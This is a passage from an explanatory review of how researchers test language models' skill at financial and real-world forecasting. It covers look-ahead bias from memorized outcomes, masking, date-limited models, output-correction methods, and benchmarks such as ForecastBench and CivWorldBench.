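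The last step tests whether recall affects the ratings of headlines. Llama rated each headline as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), much as GPT-4 did in the headline study. The researchers then estimated this regression, with additional controls for company and date:

return = b₁ × rating + b₂ × propensity + b₃ × (rating × propensity) + error

The interaction term is the product of rating and propensity. If its coefficient, b₃, is positive, the rating predicts returns better when the model recalls the outcome more strongly. A one-step rise in the rating went with a return higher by b₁ + b₃ × propensity, with estimates of 0.141 for b₁ and 0.162 for b₃. A headline rated good rather than neutral therefore went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model had no recall, and 0.30 points higher when it had full recall.

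Without the propensity in the regression, the average effect of a one-step rise was 0.21 points. An increase of one standard deviation in the propensity, or about 0.41, added 0.067 points, which is 32% of that average. The 32% is not memory's share of the signal, which Gao and colleagues do not estimate. They claim only that a positive b₃ reveals some contamination. Roughly a third of the average effect would disappear without memory if the straight-line relationship holds, because the effect with no recall was about two thirds of the average.

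A positive b₃ has another possible explanation. A model is most likely to recall events that the press covered heavily, and news about such events may move prices more, so ratings could predict better on those days even if the model didn't use its memory. The researchers respond that the interaction lost its significance in 2024, when recall was impossible. But the propensity was practically zero for every headline that year, so it hardly varied, and the regression could not have measured an interaction precisely even if one existed. The fall in the propensity at the cutoff is much better evidence that it measures memory.

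A simpler result from 2024 is better evidence of skill. On 7,568 headlines from after the cutoff, a one-step rise in Llama's rating was associated with a return 0.44 points higher, about twice the effect in the earlier years. So Llama's ratings could predict returns without memory. This is hard to reconcile with the decline Lopez-Lira and Tang found, since their strategy did worst in early 2024. However, they used different news and measured returns over different hours.

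Gao and colleagues also had Llama predict a company's capital spending two quarters ahead from the transcript of its earnings call, in which executives discuss results. An increase of one standard deviation in recall added about 12% to the effect of the prediction. The propensity was below 0.2 for 96% of these cases, probably because few articles report how a company's investment changed in a given quarter. The test can still detect memorization of obscure outcomes like these, though they are less exposed to it than famous ones.

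### Does masking work?

Masking is inexpensive and can be used with any model, but it only works if the model cannot work out what the tester removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, using a method called entity neutering. One statement still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, "design centers" and a change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified it as the first-quarter 2018 call of Ethan Allen, a furniture company.

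It also named the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The table shows how often it did so for other kinds of masked text and other groups of companies. All the text in the table dates from before the cutoff.

| Masked text | Companies | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement of an earnings call | Largest third | 66% |
| Opening statement of an earnings call | Smallest third | 31% |
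| A month of headlines (at least ten) | Largest tenth | 56% |
| One headline | Largest tenth | 7.5% |
| One sentence giving only the headline's economic logic | Largest tenth | 6.2% |

GPT-4o identified companies much less often from short texts. For the largest companies, it was right for 7.5% of single headlines. The researchers compare this with the 1.4% that random guessing would achieve, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

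To recall an outcome, a model must identify the date as well as the company. GPT-4o identified the quarter and year in 93% of Apple's earnings calls, but in only 1.4% of Microsoft's and 8% of calls by the largest third of companies. Even without the date, though, recognizing Nvidia in a call from the past twenty years is a good reason to predict a rise.

Much of this identification was inference rather than memory of the texts. Given a month of masked headlines, GPT-4o named the right company 21% of the time when the headlines came from before its training cutoff and 29% when they came from after it, though the later sample had only 133 cases. It could work out a company's identity from what the company did, which is close to the skill needed to deanonymize people.

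Masking that better hides a company's identity can also remove useful information. "A smartphone maker reported weak China demand in Q4 2018" is informative but points to Apple, while "a company reported weak demand" hides the company and most of the useful detail. If a model then predicts badly, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks skill or the masking removed what it needed. Incomplete masking can leave the company identifiable. Kim and colleagues masked the names in companies' accounts but had to leave the figures, and a set of exact figures may identify a company as well as its name does. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering the figures in financial statements reduced models' accuracy to chance.

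According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Glasserman and Lin found that masking company names in headlines improved models' predictions of returns within the period the training data covered. They attribute this to the name distracting the model. If the training data are full of praise for Apple, the model may rate bad news about Apple too favorably. Removing the name reduces this distraction, which raises the score, but also removes some of the help from memory, which lowers it. A score that stays the same after masking could therefore mean that memory played no part or that the two effects canceled out.

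### Models trained only on older text

The most direct remedy is to build the date-limited model required by the formal argument. DatedGPT is one attempt, and its ratings predicted returns about as well as those of somewhat larger ordinary models. Gao and colleagues mention a larger attempt by Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text in date order.

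These models remove look-ahead bias if the dates on their training texts are right, but they are small. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, doubt that anyone could build a historical version of a leading model. Training one just to run historical tests would cost too much, and there may not be enough old text, since much of what today's models learn from is recent. Testing a date-limited model with a few billion parameters can show that prediction is possible without memory, but not how much memory contributes to the scores of leading models, whose risks developers need to assess.

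### Correcting the answer as the model produces it

Merchant and Levy leave the large model unchanged and adjust its output with two small ones. They train one small model on the material to forget and the other on material to keep. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method computes

corrected score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

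where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 1, which makes "up" 73% likely if these are the only options. The "forget" model scores them 3 and 0, and the "keep" model scores both at 1. With α = 0.5, the corrected scores are 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 1 for "up" and 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 1.5 for "down". The probability of "up" falls to 38%.

In their experiments, the method greatly reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's recall of company takeovers, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. However, they removed a chosen list of deals, which is easier than removing everything after a date. The method is also sensitive to format. If the small models predict a ticker symbol where the large one is about to write a company name, the difference between the small models' scores is mostly noise.

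FinCAD, a method by Li, Wang and Ma, needs only one model, which it runs twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out the model's memory of what happened. It then amplifies the first set of scores and subtracts the second. It subtracts more on dates when the model is unusually confident about a company, since that suggests the model is recalling a specific outcome rather than expressing a general opinion.

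With FinCAD, the returns of Qwen2.5-14B on five famous stocks from 2010 to 2020 fell by 45% on average. An initial $100,000 in Nvidia grew to $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. Results for 2025, after the model's cutoff, hardly changed, but FinCAD is mostly inactive after the cutoff, so we can't tell much from this about whether the subtraction harms legitimate reasoning. On tests of general ability, which are a better check, four of the five models lost less than two points on average or improved, while the fifth lost 21 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

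The researchers also ranked 11 models by their historical results and compared that ranking with the models' ranking in 2025. FinCAD raised the average rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). Replacing company names with placeholders lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. The two simplest remedies therefore made the historical test a worse guide to performance on new data in this experiment, which used only one later year, one random seed and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

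Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that their method removes only part of the bias. Nobody knows what Qwen would have earned without any memory of the period, so we can't check whether a 45% reduction is too much or too little.

### Testing after the cutoff

Testing a model only on outcomes from after its training cutoff avoids all these difficulties, provided that the developer states the cutoff correctly and the model cannot find the outcomes through a search tool. The remaining problem is a shortage of data. Lopez-Lira and Tang could use 32 months of headlines because GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Far fewer are available for a model released today with a recent cutoff, so the most capable models are the hardest to test. A comparison of several models can only use outcomes from after the latest of their cutoffs.

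Some researchers therefore report a long historical test as their main result and add a short test from after the cutoff as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why this check fails when the newer sample is small. If a model is right 60% of the time on 10,000 old cases and 55% on 100 new ones, the 95% margin of error on the new figure is about 10 points either way, so the result is consistent with both 60% accuracy and guessing. To have a good chance of detecting a true drop from 60% to 55%, the tester would need more than 750 new cases, and a sample that large should be the main test.

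Judging trading results takes even more data. The margin of error for a Sharpe ratio, by the rule of thumb, is about 2 after one year and 0.5 after 16 years. No language model has been available for that long, so a precise Sharpe ratio has to include years that the training data cover.

### What happens in long historical tests

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests trading programs built on language models using data from 2000 to 2024. Earlier studies had often covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks, typically well-known ones that had done well, such as Tesla and Amazon. The paper's testing system, FINSABER, includes companies that later left the market and gives each program only information from before each trading decision.

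They first reran two programs, FinMem and FinAgent, over the six months from October 2022, a period in which earlier work had reported success. FinMem's reported return on Tesla was 62%, but in the rerun it made 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Holding the shares lost 20%. On Microsoft, FinMem lost 7% with one model and gained 13% with the other, compared with gains of 21% from holding the shares and 45% from ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method.

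The programs' advantage shrank considerably when the tests were extended to two decades and more than 100 stocks. The programs were too cautious when the market rose, so they earned less than an investor who simply held shares. They took too much risk when the market fell and lost heavily.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), which proposes a way to filter out memorized trading signals, cites FINSABER as evidence that much of the profit disappears once researchers control for look-ahead bias. But FINSABER controls for this bias only in the input. As Li, Wang and Ma point out, it does not control for bias in a model's parameters, and GPT-4o's training data covered nearly all of the two decades. If memory affected the programs' results, it probably inflated them.

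However, remembering past prices doesn't reliably lead to profit. Before the FinCAD correction, Qwen2.5-14B earned less on each of the five famous stocks than an investor who held the shares, even though its training data extended past the end of the decade. It may have recalled too few of the outcomes, or failed to act on the ones it recalled.

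## What skills does a correct financial prediction use?

Once a tester has ruled out memory, the next task is to separate the skills behind a correct prediction. Consider an invented headline, "Halden Medical Wins Three-Year, $60 Million Contract With City Hospitals", and the question of whether Halden's shares will rise or fall. A careful analyst would take four steps:

1. She extracts the facts: Halden won, the contract is worth $60 million, and it lasts three years.
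2. She recalls background that the headline leaves out. Halden already supplies these hospitals, under a contract that brings in $30 million a year.
3. She infers the effect on the company. The new contract brings in only $20 million a year, so Halden's revenue will fall by $10 million a year.
4. She judges how other investors will react. They had thought Halden equally likely to renew on the old terms or to lose the hospitals altogether, so the share price reflected an average of $15 million a year. The actual $20 million is better than that, and the shares should rise.

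A model that reacts only to the word "wins" also predicts a rise. On this headline, it scores better than a model that completes the first three steps but misses the fourth and wrongly predicts a fall.

Using more headlines doesn't solve the problem if tone and outcome usually agree. Suppose they agree on 80 headlines out of 100. A model that uses only tone scores 80%. A model that takes all four steps and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the tone is misleading, scores only five points more. The difference is clear only on the 20 headlines with a misleading tone, where the first model scores 0% and the second scores 85%.

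Tone predicts well in real data too. In the test by Lopez-Lira and Tang, FinBERT nearly matched GPT-4 on the initial reaction. But a model can get more from a text by answering specific questions about it than by rating its tone. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) describes a test in which a language model scored analysts' reports about companies on ten explicit questions, one of them about conditions in the company's industry. The scores predicted how analysts would next change their target price (the price they expect the share to reach) better than FinBERT or a count of positive and negative words did. Embeddings of the reports predicted the changes better still, so the ten questions missed some useful information. The model may not have inferred much when scoring the reports, though, since analysts often state their outlook outright.

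### Extracting and calculating

Extraction is the easiest step to check because the answer is in the text. For company accounts, testers can separately score how well a model finds the figures, calculates indicators such as profit margins from them, and draws a conclusion. A wrong conclusion from the right figures suggests that the model reasoned badly, but a wrong figure at the start can cause the later errors.

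Extraction is harder from an annual report than from a headline. The University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025) reports that current models were good at interpreting annual reports but poor at finding the important information in them. Even when a model finds the right line, the figure may need adjusting. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, which introduces a benchmark built from Chinese company reports, lists several traps, such as accounts that give a running total for the year instead of a figure for each quarter. If revenue was 40 million in the first quarter and 100 million in the first half, the second quarter brought in 60 million, and a model that uses 100 million as the second-quarter figure will overstate the company's growth.

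Testers can also change the numbers in a text to see whether a model uses them. In an experiment that Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite, altering the figures cut models' accuracy to chance, which may mean the models had been relying on recognizing the companies. But if testers alter figures at random, a skilled analyst would fail too, because the company's real earnings the next year no longer follow from the altered accounts. Multiplying every figure by the same number is a better test, since it disguises the company but preserves its margins and growth rates.

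Strange inputs can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. *NumPert* (2025) tested how well models fact-check claims with altered numbers. When a number was masked and the prompt included no worked examples, no model exceeded 26% accuracy, often because models took the mask for a placeholder and judged the claim true. Many models also treated negative numbers as typos. Models that reason at length before answering were far more robust.

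Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2023) finds that language models reason poorly with numbers, and attributes much of their apparent superiority in accounting and finance to flaws in the tests, including look-ahead bias. Language models also seem to add little when the input is only a series of numbers, such as past inflation rates. Risk.net's *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* describes an experiment in which several forecasting programs did just as well after researchers removed the language model.

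### Choosing what matters

An analyst has to decide which facts matter after extracting them and before drawing a conclusion. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this step separately in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 US companies, and the companies' accounts. The releases came from the year before and the year after the model's knowledge cutoff. For each release, the model picked the three sentences most useful for forecasting, calculated the three financial measures it considered most relevant, and predicted earnings per share a year ahead.

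The model chose similar kinds of sentences for every company, favoring early, readable, forward-looking and negative ones. Its forecasts were more accurate when it chose readable and forward-looking sentences, but less accurate when it chose negative ones. A bias toward bad news, which human readers share, seems to have led it to pick the wrong facts.

The model's choice of financial measures varied much more between companies. Its forecasts were better when it chose the measures that professional analysts emphasize. An increase of one standard deviation in this match was associated with a 16.8% lower forecast error. The model came close to analysts' accuracy where the match was good and fell short elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that language models are not uniformly weak with numbers, which qualifies Levy's finding. But their evidence is a correlation, and clearer accounts from some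 companies could make both the right measures and the right forecast easier to find.

The model's forecasts got worse after its knowledge cutoff, but its stated confidence did not systematically fall, so that confidence was not a reliable guide to the model's limits.

### Whether a strong model is strong at every step

In *FinRiskAtlas*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's knowledge of finance predicts its performance in risk review, in which staff check companies and transactions for problems such as fraud and money laundering. They gave 33 model configurations (models with particular settings) 9,742 questions in Chinese. About half the questions test knowledge, and the rest cover eleven tasks from real reviews.

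The configuration with the highest knowledge score was also the best at matching institution names and classifying risks. But it trailed the best configuration by 18 points on extracting information, 11 on calculation and 8 on predicting legal outcomes. Gemini-3-Flash-preview and Kimi-K3 differed by 0.01 points in knowledge, but Gemini led by 14 points at choosing the legal provision that applied to a case, and Kimi led by 8 points at predicting the legal outcome.

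Across pairs of tasks, the configurations' rankings had an average correlation of 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between institution matching and risk classification was −0.03. Chance lowers these correlations somewhat, because each configuration answered each question only once. Chance also inflates the gaps, because the best of 33 scores was probably raised a little by luck. But each task in the group that includes extraction has about 300 questions, so luck could explain a gap of a few points but not an 18-point gap.

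Zhong and colleagues also tested whether models can detect missing information. In the Halden example, a model without information about the old contract can't determine whether the new one is good news. The researchers took 680 decision points from 104 real reviews and had the models choose whether to proceed or request more evidence. When the human reviewer had requested evidence, Qwen3.7-Max did so only 58% of the time, and 88% of its requests addressed something that was really missing, for an overall success rate of only 51% (0.58 × 0.88). Kimi-K3 requested evidence more often and had an overall success rate of 77%. Every configuration they compared was better at reproducing the reviewers' requests than their decisions to proceed, so recognizing when the evidence is sufficient seems to be a separate difficulty.

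### Aggregating scattered text

The tests so far gave the model a document to read. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) examined what twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025 had absorbed from their training text as a whole. Each version's parameters no longer change, so the researchers treated it as a compressed summary of what the public could read up to its knowledge cutoff.

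They used each version to produce an outlook score for about 7,000 US stocks. The score is sector-neutral, meaning it compares a company with others in its sector, so general enthusiasm for technology doesn't raise the scores of all software companies. Stocks with higher scores tended to have higher returns over the following month, and analysts tended to raise their forecasts and target prices for them. The relationship with returns held after the researchers controlled for the market's valuation of each company and for standard factors, which are traits, such as company size, that tend to go with higher or lower returns.

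In regressions that pooled all twelve versions, the t-statistic was 6.02. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value this high is very unlikely to arise by chance. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, because an effect of 0.06 points with a standard error of 0.01 has the same t-statistic as an effect of 6 points with a standard error of 1. It also depends on how well the regression accounts for stocks moving together, since the 84,000 combinations of twelve versions and 7,000 stocks provide far fewer independent tests.

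Lehner and Lopez-Lira attribute the result to aggregation, mainly because in the pooled regressions the score predicted returns better for companies with many analysts than for companies with few. If prices were slow to adjust because investors neglected some companies, the score should have done better for companies with few analysts. The researchers infer that investors notice the individual documents about a well-known company but find it laborious to combine them all, while a language model has already combined them in training.

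Recall of later share prices is a less plausible alternative explanation for correct predictions here than in historical tests, because the returns come from after each model version's cutoff. A model could have recalled these prices only if later rounds of training included newer text. Three other explanations are harder to dismiss.

The model may know more about companies that more analysts cover. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's choice of financial measures was closer to experts' choices for these companies, and suggest that it had seen more about them in training. The model's outlook scores would then be more accurate for these companies even if investors had no trouble combining documents. The model could still be aggregating information, but this explanation undermines the claim about why prices adjust slowly.

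The model may also be repeating analysts' opinions. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* found that an analyst who has raised a target price tends to raise it again, so a model that had learned of the last increase could predict the next one without combining any information. Repetition might also explain some of the returns, because *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found that the text of analysts' reports predicts returns beyond what their published ratings and forecasts do. A model that repeated the main points of one good report could therefore appear to have weighed many.

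Finally, the score may reflect a lasting trait of companies that the standard factors miss. Lehner and Lopez-Lira found that the score generally predicted returns better over longer periods, apart from a dip at intermediate ones. Investors could be piecing the information together slowly, but a lasting trait could produce the same pattern, since one that adds 0.2% a month would add about 1.2% over six months even if investors learned nothing new.

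An experiment could test whether a model combines information from several documents or repeats what one of them says by giving it one document about a company, then ten, then a hundred. If no single document predicted returns but the full set did, the model would have to be combining them. In the live test in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, a model searched the web and produced nearly 156,000 daily ratings of large US stocks. The test doesn't show whether the model combined sources, because each rating could have come from a single article.

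### Why models disagree about the same headline

If models reliably infer the effects of news, they should mostly agree about the same headline. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 to models from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each model rated each headline's likely effect on the share price over the next day, week and month as GOOD, BAD or UNKNOWN, and explained its answer in under 30 words.

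Six models rated how the headline "AMC sells stake in Saudi Arabia joint venture, shifts to licensing partnership" would affect the cinema chain over the next day and the next month. For the next day, four models rated it GOOD, citing benefits such as more cash and flexibility, while OpenAI's and Google's models rated it BAD, citing lost revenue and the sale of an asset. For the next month, OpenAI's and Google's models switched to GOOD, Mistral's switched to BAD, and the other three answered UNKNOWN.

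Disagreement was usually milder. If BAD counts as 1, UNKNOWN as 2 and GOOD as 3, the average standard deviation across the six models was 0.30 for the next day, less than the 0.41 that would result if five models agreed and the sixth was one step away. For the next week, the average was 0.71, more than the 0.55 that would result from an even split between GOOD and UNKNOWN.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the models disagree because they reason differently, not because their answers vary randomly. They took the 1,000 most disputed headlines from each year and had a language model reduce each explanation to a short cause and effect. For every pair of models, they then measured how similar the causes were in meaning, and did the same for the effects. The similarity of causes averaged 0.39 when two models gave the same rating and 0.30 when their ratings differed. For effects, the averages were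 0.37 and 0.25.

This comparison cannot rule out that the ratings were random. If a model chose BAD at random and then wrote an explanation to match, the explanation would mention something bad and would differ from one written to match GOOD, even though no reasoning had produced either rating. The instruction for reducing the explanations also included the rating, which could have made the causes and effects match it even more closely.

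The models' consistent leanings are better evidence. When the cause was technological, Google's and Mistral's models tended to answer GOOD and Anthropic's tended to answer BAD. OpenAI and Azure OpenAI, which both offer GPT models, gave similar causes and effects. Random variation would not produce such patterns. But a consistent leaning isn't necessarily a difference in reasoning about the company, since a model may just answer more positively or negatively on certain subjects. Asking one model the same question several times, as *Autonomous Market Intelligence* did for companies in the Dow Jones index, shows how much its answers vary by chance. Differences between models matter only if they are larger than this variation.

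Stock returns are further evidence that the models' disagreements are not pure noise. Stocks whose headlines divided the models had lower returns over the rest of the week, and this effect was 67% smaller during ChatGPT outages. Cheng and colleagues infer that investors use these models and come to disagree with each other when the models do. The outage result supports this explanation over the possibility that ambiguous headlines divide human investors directly, since the headlines would be just as ambiguous during an outage. But it is evidence about how investors use the models more than about how well the models reason.

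The six models' ratings predicted next-day returns about equally well. The models often gave different reasons for them, so their success may depend more on a shared skill, which could simply be telling good news from bad.

### Judging how other investors will react

The last step in the Halden example has the least evidence. A company whose profit grows by 10% can lose value if investors expected 15%, so a model has to know or infer what they expected. Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy have built a benchmark that comes close to testing this. According to a summary by Steve LeCompte, it measures how well models explain share price movements around earnings announcements, and some of its prompts include an instruction to compare earnings with expectations. A model that did much better with such a prompt would be able to make the comparison but would not usually do so without being told.

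The three time horizons used by Cheng and colleagues also test whether a model's ratings reflect how investors gradually absorb news. If they did, the month-ahead ratings should predict returns across the month, but they mainly predicted the next day's return. The week-ahead ratings did predict returns over the rest of the week, though less strongly than on the first day. The models' answers changed with the horizon, but beyond a week those changes carried little information about prices.

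The financial evidence best supports the claim that models can extract facts from a short text and infer whether they are good or bad for the company. Models do this on news published after their training cutoffs, and the market's initial reaction usually matches their judgment. There is less evidence for harder inference, and the best example is that GPT-4 outperforms GPT-3.5 on headlines about insider dealings. Lehner and Lopez-Lira provide strong statistical evidence that models can combine scattered information, but nobody has yet distinguished this from repeating analysts' opinions. If models can combine information this way, the skill would matter well beyond finance, because clues to a person's identity are often scattered too. Skill with numbers varies with the model and the company. It remains unproven that models can anticipate other investors, and they can score highly on headlines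 without doing so.

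## Does skill at one kind of prediction carry over to others?

The financial tests compare models on one subject, so they can't show whether a model that reads headlines well is also likely to forecast a war or an election well.

### How researchers test for a general ability

Researchers score many models on many tests and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates across the models. They then look for a single quantity, called a common factor, that would explain the correlations. Psychologists developed the method to study human intelligence. In its simplest form, a model's score on test i is

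score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

where g is the model's level of the common factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how much test i depends on it, and sᵢ is the part specific to that test. Suppose the scores and g all have a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other. The correlation between tests i and j is then λᵢ × λⱼ, and g accounts for a share λᵢ² of the variation in test i.

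In a hypothetical example, three tasks share one common factor, with loadings of 0.9 for reading headlines, 0.8 for forecasting elections and 0.5 for identifying authors. Headline and election scores would correlate at 0.72, headline and author scores at 0.45, and election and author scores at 0.40. The common factor would account for 81% of the variation in headline scores but only 25% in author scores, so a high headline score would be a poor guide to whether a model can identify an anonymous writer.

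Three tests provide only a weak check on this theory, because researchers can usually find three loadings that reproduce the three correlations exactly. With four tests, there are six correlations to fit and only four loadings, so the data can contradict the theory.

In Zhong and colleagues' risk-review benchmark, the average correlation between tasks was 0.42. If every pair of tasks had that correlation, a single common factor would account for 42% of the variation in scores on each task. But one pair had a correlation of about zero, so even within finance, some skills seem to have little in common.

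Epoch AI, a research organization, combines models' scores on standard benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use it as an estimate of the common factor and compare a new test with it instead of with dozens of separate benchmarks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) uses figures from April 2026, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 114, GPT-4o 129, GPT-5 150 and Claude Opus 4.6 155.

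Scores on two tasks can correlate highly across models even if the tasks depend on different mechanisms inside each model. Newer models are usually trained with more data, more computing power and better methods, so they improve at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate across children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Merrill and colleagues point out that the index rises as release date, model design and each company's training methods change, so a comparison across companies can't isolate any one of these as the cause. Comparing models from a single company helps, but it is more convincing to change one feature of a model, or train it on one task, and see what else changes.

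### How closely forecasting follows general capability

ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Brier scores to grade models' forecasts of future events. Its questions come from prediction markets and public data series. Across 23 models, the rank correlation between ForecastBench scores and the Epoch index was 0.68.

Real events take months to resolve and happen only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore tests models in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and answers questions such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then let the game continue and score the answers. No model can have memorized the outcome, because nobody had played that particular game before.

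The table compares the models' ranking on 4,655 yes-or-no questions with their ranking on the index (31 models) and on ForecastBench's data-series questions (30 models). The questions at zero turns ahead only check whether the model has read the report correctly.

| Turns ahead | Correlation with Epoch index | Correlation with ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reading check) | 0.55 | – |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
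| 60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 120 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 180 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 210 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| All forecasts | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common. That share is about 46% for ForecastBench and the index, and 40% for the game and the index at the shortest horizon. Over all horizons, the correlation between the game and the index is 0.48, so the share is only 23%. With 31 models, the true correlation could be from about 0.15 to 0.7, so the data are consistent with either a weak link or a fairly strong one.

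The reading check requires no forecasting, yet it correlates with the index more strongly than the forecasts as a whole do. Some of the correlation between the forecasts and the index may therefore come from how well models read a long report and answer in the right format. This can't explain much of the difference among the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, because those models made almost no reading errors.

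Ranking well also doesn't mean forecasting well. The nine models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. The game is hard for people too. In a pilot, ten participants gave ranges for quantities instead of answering yes or no, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

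*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to test eleven models on 475 simulated worlds. The models had to forecast what happens next, infer hidden facts, such as which civilization is most aggressive, and predict the effect of a change, such as giving a civilization more money. The correlation between their combined scores and real-world forecasting results ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across four sets of results, including Metaculus's FutureEval leaderboard, but each comparison covered only four to six models. Pooling the comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73 across ten models, which is unlikely to be chance.

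The researchers conclude that their benchmark tracks a skill specific to forecasting, beyond general capability, but their figures don't support this well. In their comparison of the same models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another general measure, matched three of the four sets of results better than the game did (0.99 against about 0.87, 0.96 against 0.92, and 0.99 against 0.95). The game matched the remaining set better, but that comparison included only three models.

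In the ForecastBench tournament results from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored about 66.2, Kimi K3 65.6, GPT-5.6 Sol about 65.5 and Gemma 4 31B 61.5. The top three are within a point of each other, so the correlation mostly reflects Gemma, a much weaker model, coming last. With only four models, even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

CivWorldBench contains some evidence of separate skills. The models' ranking on forecasting quantities correlated with the general index at 0.84, but their ranking on inferring civilizations' personalities correlated at only 0.07. The second figure is hard to interpret because the models' scores on personalities were so close together that chance largely determined the ranking. They were right between 50% and 56% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. Even a statistical model with access to detailed records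 of each civilization's behavior reached only 59%.

Inferring the hidden rules of each world, such as how much research costs, is a better test because the evidence is stronger. Performance on it still had a correlation of only 0.15 with the general index. But GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 50% to 70% when Li and colleagues gave it a manual and tools, so the models may have mainly lacked knowledge of the game, rather than a separate ability to infer.

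### How well AI systems forecast real events

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. A single win is weaker evidence than a long record, because the winner among many entrants has usually had some luck.

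Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, had already claimed parity for a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. These are their own figures, as Brier scores:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (498 questions) | Heavily traded prediction markets (1,610 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| General public, median | 0.145 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.111 | – |
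| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Market price | – | 0.111 |

The gap between the system and the superforecasters is not statistically significant. Prediction market prices were more accurate than the system on questions about politics, economics and technology. The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets with forecasts on five dates each, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would be.

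The price may be hard to beat because other people have read the same news and acted on it, which is also why GPT-4 could earn so little from headlines. But an average that gave the system one third of the weight and the price two thirds scored 0.106, better than either alone.

Forecasting firms have also reported gains on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and on the stock market. Self-reported results need particular caution, because firms that lose money have little reason to publish. Profit also depends on the size and timing of bets and on any private data, so it is weak evidence about the language model a firm uses.

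### How much of the score comes from the model

The AIA Forecaster is a system in which ten copies of a language model search the news independently and each produce a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. A formula then adjusts the final probability.

Alur and colleagues tested these parts separately on the 498 ForecastBench questions. Search improved the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114. Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one improved it from 0.118 to 0.114, and the supervisor brought it to about 0.113. The formula alone improved the averaged forecast's score from 0.114 to 0.108.

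The formula, called Platt scaling, corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. It converts a probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies this by √3 and converts the result back. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 80% becomes 92%. The formula adds no information about the event, but without it the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters. Applying a similar formula to the superforecasters' answers makes the comparison fairer, and the system remained slightly ahead even with the version that gave the superforecasters their best score.

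Search mattered far more when the system forecast markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within about ten days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111. A score of 0.361 is much worse than always answering 50%, so without current news the system was often confidently wrong. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. The search drew on Bridgewater's own collection of news, so someone using the same model with an ordinary search engine might do worse.

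When a forecasting system is tested on past events, search can introduce a different kind of look-ahead bias. A query about Google's share price may return a page updated after the event, even if the tester asks only for older pages. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had several suspicious results, the overall Brier score worsened by only 0.55%, so leaks don't explain the system's success.

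Market prices can also disguise what a model contributes. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the results were:

| What the model received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor the market price | 0.116 |
| The market price | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 |
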